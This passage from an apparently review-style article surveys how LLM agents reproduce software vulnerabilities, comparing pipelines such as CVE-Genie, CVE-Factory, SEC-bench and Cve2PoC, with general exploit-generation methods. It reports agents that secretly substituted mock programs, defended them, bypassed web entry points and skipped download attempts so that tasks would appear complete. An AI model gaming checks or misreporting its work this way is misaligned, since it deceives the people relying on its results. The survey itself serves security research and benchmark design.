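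Without the patch, agents could not identify the relevant files. For an authorisation flaw in API Platform Core, a PHP framework, CVE-Genie searched unrelated parts of the code and never produced a working result. Without the advisory, most failures occurred in setting up the software and verifying the exploit. Advisories often include which versions of other libraries to install or how to recognise a successful attack, information that patches seldom contain.

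Ullah and colleagues conclude that PoCs written as code "provide the strongest guidance". The results for the 15 CVEs do not support that ranking, because removing the patch caused one more failure than removing the advisory and its PoC, but a difference of one CVE is too small to support the opposite ranking. In the sqlparse case, removing the patch made almost no difference, since the advisory already contained the exploit code, the vulnerable code and an explanation of the cause. Success probably depends on having at least one source that shows where the flaw is and how to reach it.

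In the sqlparse run without the advisory, CVE-Genie found a regression test that the developer had added in the same commit as the fix. Such tests check that an old bug has not returned. CVE-Genie used this one to work out nearly the same input as in the advisory. A CVE without a published PoC may therefore still come with a test that effectively serves as one.

With only the description, the agents had to find sqlparse's `parse` function and guess what kind of nesting would overload it. Their first run failed. In a second run from scratch, they found an input in the form of a database query, which differs from the published PoC but causes the same `RecursionError`. The time and cost in the table cover both runs.

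The nine successes with the description alone are impressive, but they come from the same easy sample as the ablation, so we can't infer from them how often the system would succeed on an average CVE that never had an advisory or a patch.

About 49 percent of the full set of 841 CVEs had no PoC, and these made up 46 percent of the 428 CVEs that CVE-Genie reported as reproduced. The success rate was therefore roughly 48 percent without a PoC and 54 percent with one. The gap is small on average but very large for some weakness types. CVE-Genie reproduced every authentication bypass that had a PoC but only 36 percent of those without one, and it reproduced no operating-system command injections without a PoC. If CVE-Factory's agents behave similarly, 30 points for a PoC is too high for many flaws and reasonable for others.

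### How the filters change the sample

Ullah and colleagues make two comparisons to show that requiring source code did not distort their sample. About 55 percent of all CVEs from the same twelve months belong to MITRE's top 25 weakness types, the same share as in the sample. Roughly half of all CVEs have no PoC or exploit details in their advisory, compared with 49 percent of the sample. The second comparison is more useful because it suggests that they did not favour CVEs with better instructions.

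The first comparison shows less than it seems to, because the top 25 includes both web flaws and memory errors, and two samples with the same total can contain very different mixes. In CVE-Genie's sample, injection flaws make up 29 percent and memory errors only 3 percent. Neither comparison covers the type of software, and the source-code rule excludes most commercial products by design. The sample is also small for such a loose rule. Ullah and colleagues count more than 40,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2025, so 841 in twelve months is only about 2 percent of a year's total. It is unclear what else kept the number so low, or whether it favoured simpler projects.

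CVE-Factory's sample is deliberately selective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline suits public, patched software that runs in containers, and that hardware, graphical programs and large distributed systems remain difficult. Yet they present the 554 CVEs as a test on the "real-world distribution", which is hard to reconcile with a score that favors easy cases. For example, they attribute the many PHP flaws to the prevalence of vulnerable WordPress plugins, which is probably part of the reason, but the score also gives PHP at least 10 points more than C.

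The score may not have raised CVE-Factory's success rate, since the reported rate was almost the same on the 31 CVEs from CVE-Genie's work, which were not filtered with such a score. Leaving out software that nobody can obtain may matter more than the exact number of points given for a PoC or a programming language.

The requirement for sanitizer output also concentrates SEC-bench in a few projects. Of the 898 candidates collected before any agent started work, 147 came from the multimedia program GPAC and 116 from the image editor ImageMagick, together 29 percent. The benchmark has since grown to 300 vulnerabilities, but they still come from only 34 repositories, according to *AgenticRepair*. An agent that handles a few file formats well could do well on much of the benchmark.

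Later benchmarks can inherit these choices and add their own. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* started with finished CVE-Factory tasks and kept only those in the top 25 weakness types that could be turned into three sizes of coding task (a function, a file and a whole repository). It then ranked these by difficulty. Because CVE-Factory had already filtered for flaws that looked easy to reproduce, the hardest tasks in the ranking are hard only relative to others that passed that filter.

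## Rebuilding the vulnerable software

Few advisories include installation instructions for the affected program. An agent that knows only a version number has to find that release, install its dependencies and get it running before anyone can test an exploit. Ullah and colleagues report that this setup takes longer than any other stage in CVE-Genie. They also examined 25 runs by hand and traced most of the variation in results to the setup.

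### From version number to running program

The agent first reads the repository, which holds the project's code and usually a README file with installation instructions. Those instructions can be wrong. In version 1.2.7 of the web application Lunary, for example, the instructions give the wrong location for files that hold essential settings. In early trials, the models consistently missed errors like this and the setup failed. This is one reason CVE-Genie has a separate planning agent.

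The planning agent describes the finished installation in ordinary text, which a later agent can misread or ignore. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) proposes a stricter method for software in general. The method keeps an explicit record of what a repository requires and which requirements are already met, then generates the build script from that record.

The next choice is between a package manager and a source build. A package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, downloads a published release and the libraries it needs. In a source build, the agent builds the program from its code and must find a compiler and libraries that still work with it. CVE-Genie tries the package manager first and falls back on the source. Source builds can take much longer. A single retry of a compiled program's build can take 10 to 15 minutes, and CVE-Genie allows only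 45 minutes for the whole CVE. In CVE-Factory's results, JavaScript had the highest success rate of any language, which Luo and colleagues attribute to npm.

Web applications also need their services to start in the right order. The Creta task ensures this with a test command that the database container runs every five seconds.

The last step is to confirm that the right software is running. For libraries and command-line programs, Ullah and colleagues queried the program for its version number. For a flaw in the text editor Vim, for example, they checked that the installed version was 9.1.1096. For servers, they ran a health check, which sends a request to the expected network port to see whether the program responds.

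A program can pass both checks and still be unsuitable for reproducing the vulnerability. For example, WordPress might respond normally and have the right version of the Creta plugin but lack the account with editor rights that the exploit needs. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific software, where a successful build and launch do not show that the required settings and functions are present. Its benchmark has 2,108 weighted checks across 54 repositories.

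Another way to check a build is to run the project's own tests. *RepoLaunch* (2026), a general tool for building repositories, accepts a build if most of these tests pass, including those for core functions. A human check of 100 accepted builds found only two incomplete. However, a patched version would normally pass the same tests, so a vulnerability pipeline still has to check that it has built the vulnerable version.

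An agent can produce far more working environments than vulnerable ones. In *Design of an AI Agent for the Generation of Vulnerable Virtual Environments*, Sannia (2025) tested an agent on 100 CVEs and got working environments for 63, "with 27% of them confirmed to be vulnerable", which could mean 27 CVEs or about 17. Docker Scout, the scanner used for confirmation, inspects a container image without attacking the program, so the true number could be higher or lower.

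### What the agents start with

CVE-Genie's virtual machine runs Ubuntu 22.04 with 8 GB of memory and comes with Python and Node.js. The agent has to install any other software it needs, and can start databases or change system settings without affecting the next run. The setup critic has access only to the log of this work, not to the machine.

SEC-bench starts much closer to a finished build because it adapts configuration files from OSS-Fuzz to give each project's container the libraries and settings it needs. The builder agent therefore does not have to work out the whole installation. Lee and colleagues call building the easiest of SEC-bench's three steps, with a success rate of 81.7 percent. The rate varied greatly between projects. It was about 95 percent for ImageMagick and 65 percent for the PHP interpreter, but the builder succeeded for only 4 of 14 candidates in liblouis, a braille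 translation library.

CVE-Factory's Builder works from a list of requirements, such as where files belong and how to configure the services. It has no access to the tests or the reference fix, so it cannot tailor a fake environment to them.

This safeguard has two gaps. First, the Generator writes the list as well as the tests and the fix, so if it has chosen to use a mock, it can put one on the list. Second, when the tests give the wrong results, the Validator repairs the environment and can rerun the tests as it works. It could therefore adjust the environment until the tests give the right results, which Luo and colleagues prevent the Builder from doing.

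### Where setups go wrong

Ullah and colleagues tested six models as setup agents on 60 CVEs from 56 projects. For each CVE, they compared the agent's commands with the official installation instructions for the vulnerable version and checked the result. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly set up 32 of the 60, using about 20 tool calls per CVE.

The other models had more basic problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually gave up. Qwen 3 often described the installation steps without carrying them out, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made frequent syntax errors when calling its tools.

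The comparison covered only fast, cheap models. Ullah and colleagues excluded stronger ones, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from this role because they would have cost $10 to $20 per CVE. The 32 successes therefore don't show the limit of what models could do in 2025, and current models are far more capable.

Three errors recurred:

- After failing to install the real software, the agent built a mock.
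- With pip or npm, it installed the latest version when it needed the vulnerable one.
- It ran a command to start a server and assumed that the server was working.

The second error is easy to miss, because the latest version usually runs perfectly well. It just no longer contains the flaw.

The setup critic looks for all three errors. It also rejected some valid setups because the agent had not run enough checks afterwards. Feedback usually solved small problems like this, since the agent only had to run another command.

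Feedback did not get rid of mocks, probably because the agent had built them when it could not install the real program. Telling the agent that its result is a mock does not give it a missing library or a correct installation guide.

Starting again on a clean machine helped more than giving the agent feedback. When Ullah and colleagues reran the failed CVEs from the set of 60, the number of successful setups rose until it levelled off at the seventh run. A new attempt may take a different route, whereas an agent receiving feedback still has to work with its earlier mistakes.

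### How a mock arises

CVE-Factory's records show how a mock can get through a whole pipeline. The real program in CVE-2025-53003 was Janssen, an open-source platform for managing user identities and logins. The Analyzer had judged it too complex, and the Checker appears to have defended the mock on the grounds that "building the full Janssen project would be very complex".

Each agent's work can look reasonable on its own. The Generator follows the Analyzer's notes and writes tests that suit a small stand-in program. The Builder receives a list that describes the stand-in and builds that program correctly. The tests then pass because they and the program came from the same plan.

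All the agents were instructed to avoid mocks, but human reviewers found 52 mocks of software that was available, in addition to the 42 of software that was not. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize finishing the task over following such rules when a faithful reproduction becomes difficult.

In *ReproBench*'s tests on router and camera firmware, agents working alone replaced the real target with a simulation in 204 of 450 runs. All five models did this, and the stronger ones did not reliably do it less often. Firmware is unusually hard to run without the device, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary web applications.

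Some of these agents gave up before they met any difficulty. For one CVE, the agent in 14 of 15 runs assumed that the firmware was unavailable and wrote a simulation without trying to download it. In the remaining run, the agent checked and found the firmware on the manufacturer's public download server.

The type of flaw also mattered. A short script can imitate a command injection, in which an attacker gets the device to run system commands, and half of the runs on these flaws went no further than gathering information. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, depend on how the real program arranges its memory, and agents obtained the firmware in 73 percent of the runs on them. If the same pattern holds for other software, mocks should be most common where the flaw is easy to imitate and the program is hard to install.

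### More than one container

Environments with more services were not always harder to build in CVE-Factory. Tasks with two containers had a 6 percent higher success rate than tasks with one, but with three or four containers the rate was 10 percent lower than for single-container tasks.

Luo and colleagues attribute the first result to how standard these environments are. Of the two-container tasks, 83 percent pair a web application with a database, as the Creta task does. Single-container tasks are more varied and include many memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are harder to reproduce. Larger environments combine less predictable sets of services. One includes a Laravel web application, the Nginx web server, a MySQL database and the Redis data store, which must all start in a workable order and reach each other over a network.

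These figures are rough. The paper does not say whether they are percentages or percentage points, or how many tasks each group contained. The group with three or more containers was probably small, because in LiveCVEBench, which consists of verified CVE-Factory tasks, 137 of the 190 tasks use one container, 46 use two and seven use more. The agents also decide how many containers to create, so a task that should have had four may count as a simpler one if they replace a complicated service with a mock.

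### Software that remains out of reach

Proprietary software is the clearest limit, since an agent cannot install it without access to a copy. The operating system causes fewer failures than one might expect, at least among open-source projects. Of the seven CVEs that CVE-Genie's Ubuntu machine could not run, four depended on how Windows handles files, two on macOS security and communication features, and one on Microsoft's ASP.NET framework and web server. A Windows virtual machine would probably make five of the seven reproducible. CVE-Factory would need a larger change, because it builds Linux containers.

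Hardware is harder to replace. Although *ReproBench* included only devices with publicly available firmware, agents triggered the real flaw in just 8 of 150 CVE-model combinations. They usually failed when starting the device's software on an ordinary computer, which lacked the hardware and stored settings the software needed.

Virtual machines can somewhat extend the range of software that can be rebuilt. A container shares its host's kernel, but a virtual machine has its own and can therefore run an old, vulnerable one. The 56 reproductions in the public archive in *NICE* include three of kernel flaws and one of a flaw in a graphical application. However, people wrote some of these recipes by hand, and the separate test of fully automatic reproduction included no kernel flaws.

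### Whether a build still works later

An environment that works today may fail in a year, like the old OSS-Fuzz builds that ARVO had to repair. Using Docker does not by itself prevent this. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) reports trying to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile, and only 56 percent produced an image. These were ordinary repositories, many of which may never have had a working Dockerfile, so the figure does not show how quickly a tested one stops working.

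The Creta task shows where changes can get in.

| Part of the environment | How the task specifies it | Could a later build differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Creta plugin | Copy of version 1.2.2 in the task package | No |
| WordPress and PHP | Image label `wordpress:6.4-php8.1-apache` | Yes, if the publisher updates the image behind the label |
| Database | Image label `mariadb:10.6` | Yes, within the 10.6 series |
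| System tools | Names without version numbers | Yes |
| WordPress command-line tool | Download link without a version number | Yes |

The vulnerable plugin, which is the most important part, will remain available even if WordPress's plugin directory removes it. The other parts can change without affecting the flaw, but some changes could break the build. For example, it would fail if a future version of the command-line tool no longer supported PHP 8.1.

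One solution is to keep the finished image as well as the build instructions. *ExploitBench* (2026) ships its environments with prebuilt programs and all the build tools, and notes that changing dependencies had made ARVO and CyberGym environments difficult to rebuild faithfully. However, *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) points out that images are large files that will become unavailable unless somebody archives them.

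*NICE* keeps a small text recipe but fixes the exact version of every component. It uses Nix, a package manager whose main collection has more than 80,000 packages and a history going back to 2003. A recipe can recreate a whole system from an old snapshot or put one old component into a recent system. To reproduce Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the recipe installs the vulnerable version 1.0.1e on an otherwise modern machine. A few recipes written by agents still passed their tests locally and then failed on the project's automatic test servers. Machines with the same software versions can differ in other ways, such as how quickly a service starts.

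Tools for building ordinary software have begun to address the same problem. *EnvPilot* (2026) ties each of its 112 benchmark tasks to an exact commit so that results don't change as the projects do. This keeps the project's own code constant, but not necessarily the libraries it downloads. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) saves a working setup with its checks and notes on earlier repairs, so that another agent can repeat the setup. Such notes could help with old CVE tasks, where the first agent may already have solved the problem a later one meets.

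CVE-Genie's stored snapshots should avoid most of these problems. But other researchers may still have to rebuild the environments, because Ullah and colleagues list only logs, scripts and intermediate files in their public release. Neither Ullah's group nor Luo's reports trying to rebuild its tasks months later.

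## Writing a proof of concept that triggers the flaw

Once the vulnerable software is running, the agent must find an input that reaches the faulty code and triggers the flaw. Lee and colleagues call this the hardest of SEC-bench's three steps. The agent can adapt a published PoC or derive a new one from the patch and the source code. Both routes matter, since 46 percent of the CVEs that CVE-Genie reproduced had no published PoC.

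### Adapting a published PoC

Published PoCs often need work before they run. The code may be out of date, or the advisory may only describe the attack in words. The SEC-bench paper cites studies in which attempts to reproduce bugs failed more than half the time, even with detailed steps, unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system matched exactly.

When a published PoC works, as in the sqlparse run, CVE-Genie's exploit agent only has to rewrite it as a script, adding comments on the expected input and an example. SEC-bench's exploiter also downloads any files attached to the bug report and records the exact commands that cause the crash.

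*NICE* relies entirely on public PoCs. Its agent runs the PoC and revises the recipe for the environment until the tests pass. For each CVE, the agent has a limit of 90 minutes, 400 model calls, 5 million tokens and $2.

### Deriving one from the patch, its tests and the source

A patch shows where the flaw was and often gives a clue to what triggers it. If the developer added a check on the length of a value, for example, the old code probably mishandled values that were too long. The agent then works backwards from that code to a point where a user can supply input, and looks for a value that passes every check between that point and the old code.

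*Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) presents PoVGen, which combines fine-tuned open models with symbolic analysis, a method for calculating what input makes a program follow a given path. PoVGen produced valid triggers for 74.8 percent of 250 CVEs that had no public trigger. It often succeeded without the patch too, but at a lower rate of 65.1 percent. That rate apparently comes from a different number of CVEs, since 65.1 percent of 250 is not close to a whole number.

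The developer's own tests can be even more useful than the patch. In the sqlparse case, a regression test gave CVE-Genie nearly the same input as the missing advisory. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) describes PoVSmith, a system that uses such tests to generate new ones for applications that use a vulnerable library. PoVSmith gives OpenAI's Codex agent the library's test as an example, along with the application function that calls the vulnerable code, and asks for a similar test that goes through the application. The library's tests make good examples because they behave differently before and after the patch.

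The source code alone can sometimes make up for a missing PoC. CVE-Genie had no PoC for a memory error in MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, but it wrote an exploit that caused the same sanitizer crash as a human-written one.

Lee and colleagues point out in the SEC-bench Pro paper that many PoC generators still depend on detailed descriptions or patches. This dependence seriously limits tools meant to handle newly disclosed flaws. It matters less for building benchmarks, where a construction agent may use any material that helps, as long as the tested agent does not receive it.

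### Try, run, revise

On either route, the agent usually needs several attempts. It guesses which input will trigger the flaw, writes that input, runs it and reads the output. An early error message may mean that the program rejected the input before it reached the vulnerable code. If the program runs normally, the agent may have chosen the wrong function, or it may have triggered the flaw without a visible effect. The agent then changes its guess or its code and tries again.

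How well this works depends on what the agent learns from a failed attempt. PoCGen, a system for JavaScript's npm packages, adds prewritten hints to its instructions. For example, if a command did not have the expected effect, the hint suggests that it was "not injected properly or escaped". *PoCEvolve* (2026) criticises this approach because each hint covers only one predefined kind of failure, and proposes adapting the instructions automatically to the failures that occur.

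Another option is to give the agent better information about the program. In their first SEC-bench study, Lee and colleagues found that agents often failed because they did not use a debugger, which would have let them stop the program and inspect its memory. Long build logs also made it hard for agents to find the information they needed. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes PAGENT, which gives the agent analysis of both the code and its behavior as it runs. The two kinds of analysis contributed about equally. On CyberGym, PAGENT with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 54 percent more PoCs than the benchmark's GPT-5 agent, although DeepSeek-V3.1 had been among the worst models with CyberGym's standard agent. Among models from 2025, better information about the program could therefore matter more than a stronger model.

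### Cve2PoC: separating a bad idea from bad code

An agent can waste many attempts correcting the code of an attack that could never work, or abandon a good idea because of a typing error. Cve2PoC, a system from Liu and colleagues, uses two loops to try to avoid both mistakes.

Before writing any code, a planner extracts the type of flaw and the likely point of attack from the CVE description. It searches the source code for matching places, using a scanner called Semgrep, and writes a plan. A second module writes the PoC and runs it. A language model then gives the attempt two scores. The tactical score, from −1 to 1, rates how well the code ran, and the strategic score, from 0 to 10, rates how close the attack came to working. The scores suggest what to do next:

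| Result of the attempt | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a syntax error or cannot find a module | Tactical −1 | Write new code for the same plan |
| The code crashes while running | Tactical −0.5 | Correct the code |
| The attack reaches its target but has little or partial effect | Strategic 3 to 8 | Adjust the code or input |
| The attack has the wrong target or no meaningful effect | Strategic 0 to 2 | Make a new plan |

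Only the last result sends the system back to the planner. Cve2PoC allows up to three rounds of planning and five of code changes, within ten minutes per CVE. If repeated corrections don't help, it makes a new plan even when the scores don't indicate a need for one.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2020-28273, a prototype pollution flaw in the npm package set-in that lets an attacker change the template from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. The first attempt reached the vulnerable code but did not change the template, so it received a strategic score of 8 and the system adjusted the input. The second could not find the package and led to a rewrite. The third and fourth made no progress and led to new plans. The fifth succeeded after the system switched to an environment that already had the package installed.

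This example supports the design less than it first appears to. The attack idea was sound from the start, and the three failures in the middle came from the environment. The new plans helped because they eventually led to a working environment, not because they corrected a misunderstanding of the flaw.

Liu and colleagues compared Cve2PoC with three other systems, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025. The three included OpenHands, a general software agent, and CAI, an agent framework for security work.

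| System | SecBench.js (387 npm flaws) | PatchEval (230 flaws in Python, Go and JavaScript) |
|---|---|---|
| Cve2PoC | 82.9% | 54.3% |
| CAI | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| OpenHands | 55.8% | 22.2% |
| PoCGen | 7.8% | Not tested |

PoCGen's score in Liu and colleagues' test looks wrong. It solved 30 of 80 path traversals, where an attacker gets at files outside the permitted folder, and none of the 307 other flaws. *FORGE* (2026) gives its success rate on npm packages as 77 percent, and Liu and colleagues mention the same figure in their background section. A complete failure on four types of flaw suggests a problem with the setup or with how the test recognised success, so CAI is the more useful comparison.

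The 82.9 percent figure is also hard to compare with results from full pipelines. The PatchEval flaws came with ready-made containers and the SecBench.js flaws were in packages that npm can install, so Cve2PoC avoided most of the work of rebuilding software. Both collections contain old CVEs, and SecBench.js includes published exploits that the model may have seen in training. Cve2PoC also judged its own success, partly from markers that the PoC prints. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) treats a script that runs and prints such a marker as a weaker result, separate from a reproduced CVE.

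The ablations on SecBench.js give better evidence about the design. Removing the planner cut success to 53.7 percent, and most failures then came from wrong attack ideas instead of faulty code. Removing the module that scores attempts and chooses the next step cut success to 59.7 percent, a drop of 23 points. But that module also stores notes on earlier attempts, and removing only those notes cut success to 72.1 percent. If the effects simply add up, the notes account for nearly half of the 23 points, and the scoring and the choice between loops account for the other 12 or so.

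Cve2PoC did worse than CAI on path traversal, scoring 46.2 percent against CAI's 71.2 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that CAI's specialised security tools made the difference. That is doubtful, because CAI hardly used those tools in their earlier study of web vulnerabilities.

### Web vulnerabilities: code that runs but does nothing

That earlier study, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), shows how much harder the job becomes when an agent also has to deal with a whole web application. The researchers first screened 20 agents on three CVEs, rating them on 16 points such as file access, error handling and ease of installation. Only OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI were good enough overall to continue. The researchers then tested each agent on 80 CVEs with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

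Given the description and source code, the best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5 percent of the CVEs within three attempts. OpenHands with GPT-4.1 had the best single-attempt result, at 13.8 percent. The weakest combination reached 10 percent in three attempts.

In a separate test of PoC writing, the agents received the exact location of the flaw and did not have to set up the application. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote PoCs that ran without errors for 70 percent of the CVEs, but only 21.3 percent triggered the flaw.

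Success on the full task varied greatly by type of flaw. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Reproduced within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | Change the template for JavaScript objects | 5 of 8 |
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request | 3 of 5 |
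| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 4 of 11 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 3 of 19 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice | 2 of 13 |
| Remote code execution | Run code on the server | 1 of 12 |
| SQL injection | Insert commands into a database query | 0 of 12 |

Prototype pollution was easiest to reproduce partly because it usually affects libraries, which need little more than installation. Reproducing many of the other flaws required a database, a web server and the right configuration. The agents had trouble finding the configuration settings in large repositories and importing the data the application needed.

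Logging in was another major obstacle. Liu and colleagues varied how much help agents got with logging in on the 12 SQL injection flaws. When a person supplied a login token, which proves to the application that a user has signed in, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67 percent of the flaws. It triggered 50 percent when told to log in by itself and 8 percent when given no information about logging in. Across all nine combinations of agent and model, the averages were 50, 28 and 3 percent, respectively.

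Despite the zero for SQL injection in the table, these models could often write an SQL injection once somebody had solved the problems around it. The study's rules made those problems worse, because agents could use only the command line and many login pages are designed for a browser. Liu and colleagues recommend giving agents control of a browser. In a test on ten CVEs, more reasoning by the model improved setup and finding the vulnerable code but did not increase the number of flaws triggered.

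### CVE-Genie's exploit stage

CVE-Genie used o3 to produce valid exploits for 16 of 32 correctly installed programs. To count as valid, an exploit had to run on the real software, clearly trigger the flaw and match the CVE description. Before receiving any criticism, o3 had 13 valid exploits "out of 27", which most likely means that Ullah and colleagues rejected 14 of o3's 27 reported successes.

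The other models had different weaknesses. When writing exploits, o4-mini often attacked a mock or produced incorrect exploits. The Claude and Gemini models could demonstrate exploits well but succeeded with fewer types of flaw.

The later run on 841 CVEs shows which flaws suited the system. The extended paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gives these counts:

| Type of flaw | All CVEs | With a published PoC | Without one |
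|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-expression denial of service | 15 of 19 (79%) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 4 | 6 of 9 |
| Authentication bypass | 8 of 15 (53%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| SQL injection | 11 of 21 (52%) | 8 of 15 | 3 of 6 |
| Information exposure | 20 of 43 (47%) | 15 of 20 | 5 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 65 of 142 (46%) | 43 of 94 | 22 of 48 |
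| Operating-system command injection | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 9 | 0 of 2 |
| Use-after-free | 3 of 10 (30%) | No cases | 3 of 10 |

These are success rates for the whole pipeline, so a failure may have come from the installation or the success check. Some groups are also very small. The zero success rate for command injection without a PoC, for example, is based on two CVEs. The large gap for authentication bypass could be due to chance, because even if a PoC made no difference, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that all four CVEs with one succeeded.

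Information exposure provides stronger evidence that a PoC can help, because the group is larger and the success rate was 75 percent with a PoC and 22 percent without one. For cross-site scripting, by far the largest group, a PoC made no difference. Perhaps these flaws are similar enough that a model can write the attack from a description, and the failures have other causes.

### Why a visible crash helps

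In regular-expression denial of service, a chosen input makes a pattern-matching rule take an extremely long time. The agent can run the PoC and see at once whether the program hangs. It can also try many inputs quickly, because each attempt is independent of the last. An active sanitizer gives similar feedback on memory errors by reporting the type of error and its location in the code.

An authentication bypass gives the agent much less feedback. The agent may have to create accounts, send several requests in the right order, and then show that it reached something it should not have access to. A mistake in an early step can spoil all the later ones without causing an error. The application returns an ordinary page, so the agent has little idea what to change.

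Even a single-request attack can be hard to confirm. CVE-Genie reproduced a flaw in Lunary that let anyone delete a dataset without logging in. The server reported success even when the agent sent a made-up dataset number, so its response did not show that anything had been deleted. To demonstrate the flaw, CVE-Genie had to add a real dataset to the database, run the exploit and check that the dataset was gone. Ullah and colleagues say authentication bypasses are hard to reproduce without a PoC because the agent has to follow an application's state over several steps in this way.

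The type of software also explains part of the pattern. Of the 19 regular-expression flaws, 15 were in libraries, and CVE-Genie reproduced 12 of those. That 80 percent rate is only slightly higher than its 73 percent for all library flaws. Regular-expression flaws may appear easier to reproduce largely because most of them are in libraries, which are easy to install.

By contrast, use-after-free flaws can cause a clear sanitizer report, yet CVE-Genie reproduced only three of ten. None of the ten had a published PoC, and at least nine were in desktop programs, operating systems or embedded and networking software, where builds are often slow or difficult. Without a sanitizer, a program may keep running after it uses released memory, because the old data can still be there. The agent can therefore rely on a crash to reveal the flaw only if it has built the software to detect such errors.

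### Newer models

The results from CVE-Genie and the web study come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are poor estimates of what agents can do now. Progress has been especially fast on memory errors. In the first SEC-bench study, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and wrote working PoCs for 18 percent of 200 flaws, even though it received the sanitizer's report. Lee and colleagues attributed the low rate to models' inability to reason about memory byte by byte. A year later, GPT-5.5 solved 58 percent of the harder SEC-bench Pro tasks.

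That improvement may not carry over to web applications, where logging in and configuring services caused many failures. Cve2PoC's tests with the newer GPT-5.2 used a sample of 100 flaws in npm packages, so they don't show whether it does. Cve2PoC succeeded on 77 percent of these flaws with GPT-5.2, compared with 66 and 68 percent with two small open models that can run on a single computer.

For the 2026 models in *ReproBench*, including GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, getting the device software to run was still the main obstacle. Only 11 CVE-model pairs scored well at that stage, but 8 of them went on to trigger the flaw. Just two CVEs accounted for 12 of the 16 successful individual runs. In one case, the firmware ran on the same type of processor as the test machine, and in the other, the manufacturer offered a version made for virtual machines.

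## Automatic checks on a finished task

Besides a working PoC, a task needs a success check that correctly classifies future attempts, including incorrect ones. A pipeline can test the check by running it on the vulnerable version of the software and on the same version with the reference fix, since the correct result is known for both.

| Code | Functional tests | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Pass | Fail |
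| With the reference fix | Pass | Pass |

The security test carries out the attack and passes only if the attack does not work, so it should fail on vulnerable code. Each of the four results can expose a different mistake:

- If the functional tests fail on the vulnerable code, the software is not running properly. In the Creta task, for example, WordPress might be unable to reach its database.
- If the security test passes on the vulnerable code, either the flaw is missing or the attack does not reach it. An agent that installs the latest release by mistake would cause this result.
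- If the functional tests fail after the fix, the fix has damaged the software, perhaps by switching off the feature that contained the flaw.
- If the security test fails after the fix, either the fix does not work or the test fails on any code at all.

Each security test has to run on both the vulnerable code and the fixed code. A misspelled web address or a missing library can make a test fail, and on vulnerable code this looks like a successful attack. Running the test on the fixed code exposes the mistake, because the test still fails when it should pass.

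Repeating the comparison after the agents have finished also helps. Lee and colleagues reran SEC-bench's PoCs and patches with a script and found that 17 instances the pipeline had accepted needed correction. Some patches would not apply because they came from commits too distant from the vulnerable code. The researchers then stepped back from the official patch one commit at a time until they reached a version where the PoC crashed the program and the patch applied and stopped the crash.

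### Mistakes that pass all four checks

A task can produce all four correct results and still be a false reproduction. The simplest case is a test that searches the source code. Suppose the fix for the Creta plugin adds a call to PHP's `basename` function, which strips the folders from a file path. A test that looks for the word "basename" in the PHP file would fail before the fix and pass afterwards without sending a request to WordPress. A tested agent could then pass by writing "basename" in a comment, while an agent that repaired the flaw in another way would fail.

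Mocks are harder to catch. A mock can contain a real flaw that the reference fix repairs, so all four results are correct but concern the wrong program. Rerunning the tests cannot reveal this, so someone has to compare the source code with the official release. Luo and colleagues had human reviewers check the code's origin, along with two other things.

The reviewers also rejected reference fixes that only upgraded the software to a safe version. Such a fix produces the right results without repairing the vulnerable code. Luo and colleagues describe another shortcut in SQL injection tasks. After several attacks through the web page failed, agents often called the function behind it directly. The flaw in that function may be real, but the test no longer shows that an outside user can reach it.

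The comparison also covers only the attacks in the test. If an attacker can reach a flaw by two routes, and the fix and the test both cover only the same one, all four results will be correct even though the software is still vulnerable.

### Three forms of success check

The pipelines use different evidence that an attack has worked, and not all of them fill in the whole table.

| Pipeline | Evidence that the attack worked | Run on fixed code | Test of normal functions |
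|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | The sanitizer reports the expected error | Yes | Only that the program compiles |
| CVE-Genie | A script written for the CVE prints a hidden flag | None described | None described |
| CVE-Factory | The attack in `test_vuln.py` succeeds | Yes | `test_func.py` |

**Sanitizer reports.** An advantage of SEC-bench's sanitizer reports is that they come from a tool no construction agent wrote. To pass the PoC task, a tested agent must cause the right type of error at the expected place in the code. The check on the patching task is weaker because the patch only has to compile and stop the original PoC from causing a sanitizer report. No test checks whether the program still does its job, so a patch that deletes the vulnerable feature could pass. Lee and colleagues checked the reference patches for this problem by hand, but a tested agent could still submit such a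 patch.

**Hidden flags.** CVE-Genie borrows its flag from hacking contests, where competitors retrieve one to prove that an attack worked. According to Ullah and colleagues, each check prepares the inputs, runs the PoC unchanged, and looks for a signal specific to the CVE. The signal can be a sanitizer report, a particular Python error or, as in the Lunary case, a missing database entry. Checks for very different flaws therefore produce the same simple output, the flag.

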